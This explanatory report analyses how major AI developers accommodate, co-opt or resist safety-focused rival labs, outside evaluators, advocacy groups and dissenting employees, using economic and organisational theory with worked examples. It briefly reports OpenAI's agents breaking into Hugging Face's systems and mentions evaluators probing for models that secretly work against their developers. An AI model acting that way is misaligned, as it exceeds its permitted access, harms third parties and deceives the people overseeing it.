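# How leading AI developers respond to safety-focused rivals, auditors and critics

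## The companies, the newcomers and the critics

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm, whether because people misuse them, because they fail, or because they act against their developers' intentions. Much of the work goes on inside the companies that develop the systems. The rest comes from founders of rival laboratories, organisations that test other firms' models, campaigners, and employees who have fallen out with their employer. Large developers have copied these people's ideas, hired them, given them desks and laptops, paid them, dismissed them, served them with subpoenas, and spent money to oppose laws they wanted.

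### What the incumbents hold

Here, "incumbent" means one of the few developers already building the most capable AI models. At the end of 2026, the incumbents are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google; Meta; and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which now belongs to SpaceX and is also called SpaceXAI. Executives from all five and from the chip maker Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). They promised, among other things, to let an independent auditor or evaluator assess their companies' safety practices.

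Outsiders need a lot of help from these companies to assess anything. Anyone can pay to question a released chatbot, but not the versions still in training or those a company runs only for its own staff. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to give a few selected outsiders some of this internal access. The list in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* gives an idea of what other outsiders lack: model checkpoints (copies of a model saved at successive stages of training), source code, training data, monitoring systems, and conversations with the researchers.

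Companies guard the facts about their own accidents just as closely. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Three researchers from outside nonprofits investigated with OpenAI's permission. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had two days on site at first and six in total. There was so much material that they used AI agents for much of the reading, although they rated the agents' judgement well below a human researcher's.

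Newcomers also need computing power, which is very expensive. According to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026), Google, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle spent $230 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, more than double the figure a year earlier. Even an established company may rent computing power from its competitors. CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing* reports that Anthropic has committed up to $120.5 billion to SpaceX and between $125 billion and $150 billion to Google. SpaceX trains its own competing model, Grok, on the same infrastructure, and either side can end the contracts on 90 days' notice after the minimum terms end in early 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO Puts SpaceX In Spotlight*. A new laboratory starts from a much weaker position than Anthropic.

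Leading AI companies are the obvious next employer, or the previous one, of many people who scrutinise them, because most people who know enough to test a leading model could also help to build one. Beth Barnes, who runs the evaluator METR, used to work at OpenAI. The companies also have the money to hire such people. OpenAI raised $122 billion and Anthropic $95 billion in the first three quarters of 2026, by Understanding AI's count, and Anthropic's stock market listing in November raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

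### Who presses them, and with what

A rival laboratory competes with incumbents for researchers, investors and, later, customers. If its founders mean what they say about safety, they also want the incumbents to adopt its practices. The rival can threaten to hire away staff, and its existence invites an unflattering comparison. Anthropic, founded in 2021 by people who had left OpenAI, is the most important case, and its history comes at the end of this section. Safe Superintelligence is a purer example of a safety-focused rival. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, started it with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, a month after he left OpenAI. Their founding statement, quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI founder Sutskever sets up new AI company devoted to "safe superintelligence"*, declared that the company's only goal was to develop smarter-than-human AI safely, "insulated from short-term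 commercial pressures". Hetzner (2024) observed that the statement did not make clear how the company would cover its costs or give investors a return. Without a product, it cannot take customers from OpenAI, so it can put pressure on OpenAI only through recruitment and reputation.

Outside evaluators test a developer's models or examine its safety practices. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies how well models can work on their own and what could go wrong when they do. Apollo Research looks for models that secretly work against their developers' intentions. Under an arrangement with OpenAI, Transluce looks for gaps in the company's own alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. Most such groups are small nonprofits. They want access, time and permission to publish. In October 2026, for example, METR asked developers for private interviews with staff,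 prompt publication, and openness about whatever a company had withheld.

If a company refuses an evaluator's requests, the evaluator can say so publicly and keep its name off the company's safety claims. That threat has carried more weight since the September accord, because a company that pledges independent scrutiny during a dispute over its models' misbehaviour needs someone credible to provide it. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes how evaluation went from a quiet part of the industry to the centre of its defence in about two months. Companies still have more leverage, because they can go to another evaluator, while an evaluator that loses access to the leading models loses most of its subject matter.

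Advocacy groups are less exposed, since they can do much of their work without help from the companies. Encode, which began as a student movement, co-sponsored a 2024 California bill on catastrophic AI risk, which the governor vetoed. The Midas Project monitors whether developers keep their published safety promises. The Center for AI Safety, which also does research, is best known for a one-sentence statement in 2023 that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both signed it. Groups like these want binding laws and want companies to keep their promises. They can use bills, bad publicity and the courts, but they have little to withhold from the companies except their approval. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reported that a coalition of advocacy organisations is suing Anthropic and other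 developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm.

Critical employees, by contrast, have the inside knowledge that everybody else lacks, but the company controls their salary and shares and has their signature on a confidentiality agreement. Some want a change of course, and some only want to be able to talk to outsiders without fear. They can resign publicly, as Anthropic engineer Jacob Coxon did in September 2026 with a post that called for a pause in development. The companies then treated his post as a chance to advertise their own safety efforts, according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, so a public resignation does not always have the intended effect. Employees who stay and talk also take risks. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what a spokesperson called breaches of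 its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they had lost their jobs because of their dealings with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

People and information also move between these groups. An evaluator can use an employee's account to decide what to investigate, a campaigner can draw on the evaluator's findings to draft a bill, and dissatisfied employees can leave to start a rival company.

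### Three responses and four questions

Accommodation means that a company gives a newcomer or critic something of substance and lets them keep control of their own work. Co-optation means that the company gives them a place, money or status but keeps control of the important decisions. Resistance means that the company turns them away or makes their work harder by legal, commercial or political means. Accommodation and co-optation can be hard to tell apart at first because a company may announce both in the same way. The next section discusses why companies choose one response over another.

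Four questions help. Who sets the scope of the work? Who chooses the people? Who pays? Who decides on publication?

The autumn of 2026 supplies an example for each.

- **Scope.** OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would cover less than METR had proposed, as Mother Jones noticed.
- **People.** In many cases, by the same account, OpenAI approves the members of the assessors' teams and picks the staff they may talk to.
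- **Payment.** Anthropic funds the evaluation work of the consultancy Accenture directly, while the nonprofits with which it has discussed pilots would spend their own money, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.
- **Publication.** Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers, and those in the lowest need its approval to publish, a system laid out in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

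The answers do not add up to a score, and some matter more than others. Freedom to publish probably matters most, because an evaluator who has it can also tell readers that the company narrowed the scope, vetoed a colleague or paid for the work. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is an example. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo may not publish what it learned only from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally vouches for it, but if OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits the conclusions.

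A hypothetical case shows how accommodation can slide into co-optation. A developer offers a small evaluator three weeks with an unreleased model. The evaluator will design the tests, use its own staff and fund the work from its own grant, and the developer asks only to remove genuine trade secrets from the report. All of that is accommodation. Then the developer's lawyers add a requirement that the company approve the report before publication. The scope, staff and funding are unchanged, and the evaluator will learn as much as before, but the company now decides what anyone else learns. It may never have to refuse approval, because an evaluator that hopes to see the next model has a strong reason to soften the draft before submitting it. The deal is now co-optation, though possibly nobody involved meant any harm.

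A little arithmetic shows what readers lose, even if the evaluator softens nothing. Say the odds that the model has a serious fault are even. The evaluator catches four faults in five, and raises a false alarm over one sound model in ten. If it publishes whatever it finds, a clean report brings the chance of a fault down from 50 per cent to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.9} \approx 18\%.$$

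Suppose the developer strikes the same bargain with three independent evaluators, approves one clean report if it gets any, and shelves the rest. A faulty model will get at least one clean report about 49 per cent of the time ($1 - 0.8^3$), and a sound one almost always will. A reader who sees the clean report and knows of this arrangement should put the chance of a fault at about 33 per cent. A reader who doesn't know of it will still put the chance at 18 per cent, because the published text could be identical to a report from a single evaluator.

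Small changes to the contract can undo much of this. The approval requirement could lapse after thirty days, or the evaluator could keep the right to announce that the company had withheld approval. Real agreements vary in how much control they give the company. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, works in Anthropic's lowest tier, under much the same clause as the invented evaluator, though Anthropic has said that it will consider wider rights later. METR is in the highest tier, where Anthropic can demand narrow redactions but cannot veto the findings, and METR can challenge the redactions in public. So one company can accommodate one evaluator and, at least on publication, co-opt another in the same month. Both labels describe the terms of an agreement, whatever the company's motives.

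The same four questions apply to other newcomers, with some adjustment. A company that hires a critic onto its safety team normally controls the answers to all four, however sincere the job offer, so the remaining question is how much freedom it gives back to the critic. When a company resists a newcomer, there is no offer to examine, and the relevant measure is the burden the company imposes.

### Anthropic on both sides

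Anthropic is both a newcomer and an incumbent. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, was vice president of research at OpenAI until the end of 2020, when he left with his sister Daniela and several colleagues. He gave his fullest explanation for leaving in early 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. His group had noticed that models kept improving as developers added data and computing power, and it expected this to continue until models cost billions of dollars to train and had serious consequences for the economy and national security. He said OpenAI's leaders broadly agreed with the forecast, but his group doubted that they took seriously the resulting duty to make such unpredictable systems safe. He declined to go into the details. By June 2026 he was blunter. Business Today (2026) reported that he told an interviewer he saw no point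 in arguing with people whose vision he did not share and whom he did not trust.

These are a competitor's recollections, and The Decoder, drawing on the journalist Keach Hagey, gives a less flattering version. It describes a quarrel over who would control the language-model projects, in which Amodei tried to keep OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman away from the work and felt that colleagues passed him over for recognition and important meetings. The same account also describes a dispute of principle. Amodei, unlike Brockman, found the idea of one day selling human-level AI to governments unacceptable. The two versions may both be true, since people who distrust their managers' judgement on safety will often want control of the project as well.

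Six years after its founders left OpenAI, Anthropic has outgrown it. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 against OpenAI's $10 billion, according to CzechCrunch's *OpenAI se topí ve ztrátách, Anthropic mu byznysově utíká* (2026), which relies on the Wall Street Journal. Anthropic still has the legal form of a safety-minded entrant. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its share sale, commits it to a public benefit purpose and describes a trust of financially disinterested outsiders that elects most of the board. However, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the founders keep 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters and, together with the employees, can overrule the trust. He also concludes that Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators by its own decision but will not slow down unless the whole industry does. Much like OpenAI,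 Anthropic now faces staff resignations, a lawsuit from campaigners and requests from evaluators for wider access, and the same four questions apply to its responses.

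## How a company chooses between accommodating, co-opting and resisting

Economists and sociologists worked out most of the relevant theory before today's AI companies existed, with dams, mines and chemical plants in mind. The economists mostly ask which response to a rival or a campaign costs the company least. The sociologists focus more on how an organisation keeps the support it needs to survive. Between them, they describe two basic ways a company can deal with an unwelcome newcomer. It can make the newcomer's work more expensive, or it can give the newcomer less reason to do it.

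### Keeping a rival out or living with it

*The Fat-Cat Effect, the Puppy-Dog Ploy, and the Lean and Hungry Look* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1984) gives the standard economic account of how an incumbent treats a new competitor. In its model, a company makes an investment it cannot easily undo, such as a factory or an advertising campaign, before a rival decides whether to enter the market. The investment makes the company "tough" if it lowers the rival's expected profit, and "soft" if it raises that profit.

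A company that wants to keep a rival out should be as tough as it can. It should invest heavily if investment makes it tough (the "top dog" strategy) and hold back if investment would make it soft ("lean and hungry"). If keeping the rival out would cost too much, the best policy depends on how the rival reacts to aggression. Where companies compete on price, one price cut usually provokes another, so the company does better to seem harmless. It can invest little in whatever would make it tough (the "puppy dog") or a lot in whatever makes it soft (the "fat cat"). Where companies compete on capacity, a rival tends to shrink when the company expands, so the top-dog strategy works well even against a rival that will stay in the market. *The Fudenberg-Tirole Taxonomy*, a set of teaching notes, summarizes the top-dog strategy as a commitment to be tough so that rivals will be soft.

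Advertising can turn an incumbent into a "fat cat" that has secured many customers and would rather keep its price high for them than start a price war over the rest, so a newcomer has less to fear. Rasmusen (2001) points out that this argument depends on an unstated assumption that later advertising cannot reach the customers the incumbent has secured. An AI developer may be in a similar position with business customers who have built their software around its model, but only while switching is hard.

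The classification also holds only if the investment has no direct effect on how the competitor will react, as von Ungern-Sternberg showed in *A Note on Fat Cats and Puppy Dogs* (1999). Safety research often has such an effect. When an incumbent publishes a good method for testing models, its rivals can use it too, which directly changes their costs and plans.

In Fudenberg and Tirole's theory, an incumbent accommodates a rival only by competing with it less fiercely, not by giving it access, money or information. The theory also leaves out buying the rival, which some drug companies have done to shut down a competing project.

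### Raising a rival's costs

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares two ways of attacking a competitor. A company that sells below cost to drive a competitor out loses money immediately, usually faster than its smaller victim, and may never earn it back. If it raises the competitor's costs instead, it can gain at once. The competitor sells less, so the company can raise its own price or take some of its customers, even if the competitor stays in business. A threat to do this is also easier to believe, because the company profits from carrying it out.

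In one American antitrust case, the department store chain Broadway-Hale allegedly persuaded suppliers not to sell to a competing shop, Klor's. In another, an industry-wide wage agreement hurt small firms that relied on labour more than it hurt large ones that relied on machinery. Salop and Scheffman note that a compulsory government product standard might also shut out rivals and cost the dominant company almost nothing.

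The strategy pays if, at the dominant company's existing output, it raises the market price by more than the company's own average cost. In their set-up, many small competitors sell whatever is profitable at the going price. It follows that the price rises by

$$\Delta p = \Delta m \cdot \frac{(1-\sigma)\,\varepsilon_s}{(1-\sigma)\,\varepsilon_s + \varepsilon_d},$$

where $\Delta m$ is the increase in the small competitors' marginal cost (the cost of one more unit) and $\sigma$ is the dominant company's market share. The elasticities $\varepsilon_s$ and $\varepsilon_d$ measure how strongly the competitors' supply and the customers' demand respond to price. Suppose the dominant company has 60 per cent of the market, $\varepsilon_s$ is 1 and $\varepsilon_d$ is 0.5. A rule that adds $9 to the small competitors' marginal cost then raises the price by $4. The dominant company comes out ahead if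 the rule costs it less than $4 a unit, so it can profit from a rule that raises its own costs too.

Many of the costs a safety law would impose on a small AI laboratory, such as an annual audit or a compliance team, would be fixed. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, observe that the traditional theory of raising rivals' costs concentrated on variable costs, which grow with output. A fixed cost is hardest to bear for the company with the least revenue, and it can stop a newcomer from starting.

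The theory fits critics less well than competitors. A company can impose costs on an advocacy group, for example with a subpoena that takes the group's lawyers weeks to answer. But the group sells nothing, so these costs don't win the company customers or let it raise its prices. The company benefits only if the group campaigns less, and such tactics may anger the group into campaigning more.

### Giving outsiders a place

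The modern idea of co-optation comes from Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949). The book studied the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and promoted modern farming in a poor region of the American South. Betz (1964), in *Philip Selznick*, quotes Selznick's definition of co-optation as "absorbing new elements into the leadership or policy determining structure" of an organisation to ward off a danger to it.

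In his study of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), Philip Selznick distinguished two forms of co-optation. In formal co-optation, an organisation gives outsiders a visible role and shares responsibility with them, but not power. The TVA did this with local farmers' associations, which helped carry out its programmes but did not choose them. In informal co-optation, the organisation gives real influence to people who are strong enough to hurt it, and neither side publicises this. The TVA let the region's agricultural colleges and their allies among the better-off farmers steer its farm policy, and it came to side with them in disputes with other federal agencies.

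People who accuse AI companies of giving critics a title but no power over decisions are describing formal co-optation. Informal co-optation would be harder to see, because the critics' influence would not appear on the organisation chart. For example, a developer might postpone launches whenever its safety researchers object, but never admit that they can stop one.

Later work supports Selznick in part. *Desperately Seeking Selznick* argues from five years of performance data on 500 organisations that outside networks can bias an organisation's work towards clients who are already better off. *Power Plays*, a historical reanalysis of the TVA, puts more weight on political conflict and "ruthless domination", so co-optation may not fully explain even Selznick's original case.

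### Facing several critics at once

Christine Oliver's *Strategic Responses to Institutional Processes* (1991) ranks responses to outside pressure by how actively an organisation resists. It can acquiesce, compromise, avoid the demand (for instance by complying only on paper), defy it, or manipulate the people who make it. Oliver classes co-optation as manipulation, which makes it a more active form of resistance than open refusal. A company that co-opts an evaluator gives them more than one that turns them away, but it may also influence their judgement.

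Oliver expects organisations to comply when they stand to gain legitimacy or efficiency, and when they depend on whoever is asking. She expects more resistance when different groups make conflicting demands, because the organisation cannot satisfy them all. AI developers have customers who want better models soon, investors who want revenue, and evaluators who want more time before each release.

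*Private Politics, Corporate Social Responsibility, and Integrated Strategy* (Baron, 2001) models an activist who tries to change a company's practices directly rather than through legislation. The activist's influence comes from the chance that the public will support the cause. In an article for general readers, Baron (2003) gave the example of Greenpeace's campaign against Coca-Cola over HFCs, greenhouse gases used for refrigeration. As public pressure grew, the company announced that it would stop using them by the 2004 Olympics.

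Baron's theory allows three motives for a concession: the company expects to profit from it, its managers care about the cause, or an activist has threatened the company. The announcement may read the same in all three cases. The motive matters later, when the campaigners have moved on and the company has to decide whether to keep its promise. Baron also considered the effect on competitors, which may gain customers when a campaign targets one company, unless the public blames the whole industry.

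*The Industrial Organization of Private Politics* (Baron, 2012) extends the study of activists who confront companies to include those who cooperate with them. A developer under attack from campaigners has good reason to look for a cooperative partner, if only to have a respectable answer to them. An evaluator may therefore get better terms because someone else is suing the developer.

### Volunteering enough to stop a law

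A company can also concede just enough that critics no longer think it worth the effort to push for a binding law. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett modelled this for polluting industries in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (1998 working paper, published in the *Journal of Law and Economics* in 2000).

The game has three stages. In the first, the companies choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. In the second, consumers see the result and decide whether to pay the cost of organising and entering politics. If they do, both sides lobby, and the government sets a rule that depends on how much each side spends. In the third, the companies make and sell their goods under whatever limits apply.

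Consumers stay out of politics if the voluntary cut leaves them at least as well off as a fight would. The companies therefore need to go only as far as the level $Z$ at which

$$U^N(Z) = U^I(Z) - f.$$

Here $U^N(Z)$ is a consumer's welfare if nobody campaigns, $U^I(Z)$ is their welfare after a campaign, net of lobbying expenses, and $f$ is their share of the cost of organising. Because organising and lobbying are expensive, $Z$ can be lower than the level a law would have required. The companies will offer $Z$ only if it leaves them more profit than offering nothing and fighting the law.

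If organising costs are very high, consumers cannot afford to campaign, so the companies offer nothing. Maxwell and colleagues call such consumers "blockaded". If organising costs are very low, preventing a campaign may take so large a concession that the companies prefer to fight. A modest subsidy for critics' expenses can therefore force companies to start making concessions, but a generous one can make them stop, which may leave both sides worse off.

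Voluntary pollution cuts keep critics from campaigning, although similar generosity would invite a competitor into the market. A would-be competitor earns the same by staying out whatever the incumbent does, so a softer incumbent only makes entry more attractive. Critics have to live with the pollution whether they campaign or not, so each voluntary cut also makes them better off if they don't campaign. In the model, it improves that outcome faster than it improves the outcome of a campaign.

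The cut must be binding, however, as when it is built into a factory's design. If a company can reverse its cuts once critics stop pressing it, they have reason to continue. By this standard, a safety framework that a developer can rewrite at will is a weak commitment.

Companies also have trouble deciding who should make the concessions that prevent a law, because each would like the others to make them. Even without coordinating, a company will contribute a little when its own contribution decides whether a campaign for the law happens. But companies can prevent a law in fewer situations this way than if they acted together, so Maxwell and colleagues favour letting them coordinate on pollution without fear of antitrust prosecution.

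The paper's evidence comes from seventeen toxic chemicals whose release the American government did not regulate. Companies nevertheless cut their releases by 40 per cent between 1987 and 1992. Releases per dollar of output were lower in states where more people belonged to two large conservation groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council. In the paper's estimate, releases were lower by about 5 per cent of the average for each additional member per thousand residents, after allowing for the possibility that pollution itself affects membership.

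This is consistent with the model, but there are other possible explanations. A new law made companies report their pollution from 1987 onwards, and polluters' share prices fell when the figures first came out, so some companies may have cleaned up to please investors. Lyon's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* mentions another possibility, that pollution is a symptom of waste and companies save money by reducing it.

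### A simplified version with invented numbers

The following sketch is ours, not Maxwell and colleagues', and all its numbers are invented. It has one company, and it replaces the lobbying contest with the simpler assumption that the critics win if they campaign.

Let $s$ be the level of safety that an AI company provides voluntarily and $s^*$ the level that a law would impose. Critics gain $b$ from each unit of safety, and a campaign costs them $F$. They campaign if

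$$b(s^* - s) > F,$$

so the company volunteers the lowest level at which they stay at home,

$$s = s^* - \frac{F}{b}.$$

Suppose a law would require 8 units of safety ($s^* = 8$), each unit is worth 10 to the critics ($b = 10$) and costs the company 4, and campaigning for the law would cost the critics 30 ($F = 30$). The company volunteers 5 units at a cost of 20, whereas the law would cost it 32. The critics are no worse off than if they had campaigned, because the law would bring them 80 in benefits minus 30 in campaign costs, and the 5 voluntary units give them the same 50 without a campaign.

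Now suppose that the company puts legal pressure on the critics before it decides how much to volunteer. If the pressure raises $F$ to 50, the company needs to volunteer only 3 units, at a cost of 12. But the pressure may backfire. If it brings the critics donations and press coverage, $F$ could fall to 10, and the company would have to volunteer 7 units at a cost of 28. With a probability $p$ of backfire, the company can expect to pay

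$$12(1-p) + 28p = 12 + 16p,$$

which is less than the original 20 only if $p$ is below one half.

That calculation leaves out what the company spends on its own lawyers. If they cost 2, $p$ must be below three eighths for legal pressure to be worthwhile. The figure of one half also depends on $F$ rising or falling by the same amount. If a backfire made campaigning free, the company would have to volunteer all 8 units, and legal pressure would be worthwhile only if $p$ were below two fifths.

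In the sketch, co-optation can work by lowering $b$. Suppose the company appoints some well-known critics to an advisory board, and their followers conclude that a law would do less good than they had thought. If $b$ falls from 10 to 6, the company volunteers 3 units, the same as when it raised $F$ to 50. The board is worth having if it costs less than the 8 the company saves, but it can also backfire if its members resign in protest.

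Legal pressure therefore works by raising critics' costs, while voluntary measures work by reducing their motive. An advisory board can also reduce their motive by changing what they believe. Only the voluntary measures make the public safer. In this example, successful legal pressure and a successful advisory board each reduce the level of safety from 5 to 3.

### What the sketch leaves out

When there are several companies, each may hope that the others will satisfy the critics. Five large AI developers might be less prone to this than fifty small ones, but Maxwell and colleagues are less sure, because an industry with fewer companies may also face less pressure to act. They cite a study of American polluters that found voluntary cuts were more common in less concentrated industries.

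The company may also not know how strict the law would be, which can change its best choice a great deal. Keep $b = 10$ and $F = 30$, but suppose that $s^*$ is equally likely to be 6 or 10. The average is still 8, for which the best choice in the sketch was to volunteer 5 units. But if $s^*$ is 10, 5 units will not prevent a campaign, and the company will pay 40 under the law, so the expected cost of volunteering 5 units is 30. Volunteering 7 units would prevent a campaign in either case and cost 28. Volunteering 3 units would prevent one only if $s^*$ is 6, and has an expected cost of 26. Preparing for the average law is therefore the most expensive of the three options.

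The sketch leaves out employees. People move between the companies and their critics, so some employees may leave if their employer starts to harass former colleagues. Skilled researchers are hard to replace, so legal pressure can cost a company more than its lawyers' fees.

The sketch also leaves out leaders who believe their own warnings. If they value each unit of safety at more than the 4 it costs, they will provide 8 units or more whether or not anyone campaigns. Sincere leaders can still resist critics, because they may think the critics' preferred law would slow down the most careful company and help a reckless one.

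### What to look for among AI developers

Each theory leads to an expectation about AI developers that evidence could contradict.

| Theory | What AI developers should do | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fudenberg and Tirole on entry | Fight newcomers that want the same customers, unless a fight would start a costly price war | Developers fight hardest against laboratories with nothing to sell |
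| Salop and Scheffman on rivals' costs | Support rules that are harder on small rivals, and oppose exemptions for them | Developers support strict rules that apply only to themselves |
| Selznick on co-optation | Give critics visible roles when legitimacy is in doubt, and share real power only with those who could do harm | Developers give weak critics control over launches or publication |
| Oliver on outside pressure | Give way to groups they depend on, and resist more when demands conflict | Concessions have nothing to do with dependence |
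| Baron on private politics | Respond to campaigns that the public supports, even if no law is likely | Popular campaigns achieve nothing until a bill is close to passing |
| Maxwell and colleagues on forestalling | Promise more as a law becomes more likely, and drop promises that are not binding when the threat fades | Costly promises survive long after the threat has gone |

The same action often fits more than one row. Innes and Sam (2008) list several reasons a company might reduce pollution voluntarily, including discouraging lobbying for tighter standards, encouraging standards that hurt its rivals, and avoiding boycotts. A developer that calls for compulsory safety audits could have similar reasons or simply believe in audits.

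The details of the proposal help distinguish these motives. A developer that mainly wants to burden its rivals should lose interest once lawmakers exempt small companies. One that wants to prevent a stricter bill should lose interest when that bill fails. One that believes in audits would keep paying for them after both events, and would keep admitting the auditors after they publish embarrassing findings.

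## How large developers treat rival safety-focused labs

Google and Amazon have each invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, even though its models compete with theirs. Other large developers have tried to buy safety-focused newcomers or hire their founders. These choices depend heavily on the price of computing power, which newcomers often have to buy from competitors.

### Buying a share

Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and may invest another $20 billion, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*, which draws on Anthropic's registration statement. Google promised up to $40 billion in April 2026. Business Standard's *Google strengthens AI push with $40 billion investment in Anthropic* reports that the terms were $10 billion immediately and $30 billion more if Anthropic met performance targets.

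Amazon and Google's investments in Anthropic gave them large stakes but no votes. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* puts Amazon's holding after the November listing at 14.7 per cent and Google's at 13.7 per cent, all in non-voting shares. Amazon has no board seat and cannot send an observer. Google had accepted similar limits by March 2025, when Android Police's *Court documents show Google is heavily invested in AI startup Anthropic* described its stake. Both companies also have ownership caps. Amazon could reach 23.8 per cent by converting all its notes (loans it can exchange for shares), but it chose not to waive its cap. Google's cap is 14.99 per cent, according to Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026).

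On paper, these investments accommodate a rival, since Anthropic gets the money and keeps control of its work. The two investors have also done well, with stakes worth a combined $260 billion to $290 billion at the share prices Anthropic proposed before its listing.

A stake in a rival also reduces how much a developer loses when customers switch to that rival. Suppose, with invented figures, that a business moves $100 of spending from Google's Gemini to Claude, and Google loses $40 of profit. Anthropic spends $30 of the $100 on Google's computers, and Google keeps $10 of that as profit. If Anthropic makes a profit of $20 on the customer, Google's 13.7 per cent share of it is worth $2.74. Google has recovered $12.74 of its $40, mostly as a supplier. It would still rather have kept the customer, but it has less to gain from a price war than a competitor with no stake, so in Fudenberg and Tirole's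 terms the investment has made it a softer competitor.

Anthropic mainly loses some of its freedom to slow down. Google's extra $30 billion depends on performance targets. Amazon has also agreed to provide up to $15 billion in financing, in $5 billion instalments, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. A laboratory that delayed its expansion for safety reasons could miss those milestones, which would make the delay expensive even if Amazon had no voting power.

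### Selling it computing power

Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on infrastructure in 2025, when its revenue was $4.6 billion, according to AI Central's *The AI Landscape* (2026). A newcomer with costs like these needs outside money until its revenue covers them, and cloud companies can offer both the money and the computers.

In return, Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services by April 2036. If it uses less, it must pay the difference, and it can cancel only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract. The commitment is more than eight times what Amazon has invested so far. Amazon has to build and run the data centres, including a large campus devoted to Anthropic's models, so the money isn't all profit. But the deal gives Amazon a customer for those data centres, and Amazon can profit even if Anthropic's shares do badly.

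A safety-focused company's obligation to pay for unused computing capacity may matter more than who owns its shares. If Anthropic spread its $110 billion commitment to Amazon evenly over ten years, it would owe about $5.5 billion for a six-month pause, even if it used no capacity. If it paused only training, it would owe the same amount but waste less of it, because it could still use the machines to serve customers or do safety research.

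The cloud companies also sell Anthropic's models. In the first half of 2026, 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue came through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which develop competing models. A supplier in this position could raise Anthropic's costs, as in Salop and Scheffman's theory, or steer customers to its own model. Amazon and Google would bear part of the damage as long as they own so much of Anthropic.

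Besides renting computing power from SpaceX, Anthropic has signed deals with the chipmaker Broadcom and the cloud companies CoreWeave and Akamai. Having several suppliers makes it harder for any one of them to dictate terms, but each long contract adds to Anthropic's fixed costs. AI Central puts its computing commitments for the next decade at $518 billion. A smaller laboratory could not sign contracts of that size, so it would have fewer suppliers to play off against one another.

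Competition authorities have examined these arrangements without stopping them. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered five companies to provide information about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The FTC put the investment involved at more than $20 billion. In the agency's announcement of its staff's findings a year later, FTC chair Lina Khan warned that such partnerships could lock companies in, deprive start-ups of important inputs and expose sensitive information.

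*Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), an FTC staff report, takes no position on whether anyone had broken the law. Two of the five commissioners dissented from part of the report, according to the *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025). President Trump made Ferguson chairman days later. By August, the law firm Troutman considered the report's significance uncertain (*Cloud and Competition Policy*, 2025).

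In 2024, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority reviewed Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic and did not open a full investigation into either. It decided in September that Amazon's investment fell outside its merger powers, because Anthropic's British sales and the companies' combined market share were too small. In November it concluded that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. The decision on Amazon might be different now, because Anthropic's British sales have probably outgrown the sales threshold. Its worldwide revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 alone. The decision on Google rested on who controls Anthropic, which has changed much less.

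### Hiring its founders

Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence to escape commercial pressure. It has no product to sell, so it depends even more than Anthropic on investors. Like Anthropic, it has got money and computing power from companies with a commercial interest in AI. Reuters reported in April 2025 that Alphabet and Nvidia had invested in it, and that Google, which Alphabet owns, was selling it access to Google's specialised AI chips.

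Meta tried to buy Safe Superintelligence in 2025, when investors valued it at $32 billion, but its co-founder Ilya Sutskever refused. Meta then hired Daniel Gross, the startup's chief executive and another co-founder, and Sutskever took over his role. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that November, Sutskever said Gross was the only person who had left for Meta. Renbarger and Weber (2026), in *AI Talent Wars a Wildcard for Founders & Investors as Valuations Soar*, attribute Gross's departure to money.

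By hiring Safe Superintelligence's chief executive, Meta got an experienced founder without having to persuade Sutskever or the other shareholders to sell. A single hire also gives competition authorities less to examine than an acquisition does. Safe Superintelligence lost a leader who could raise money and recruit, but Sutskever still controlled the research.

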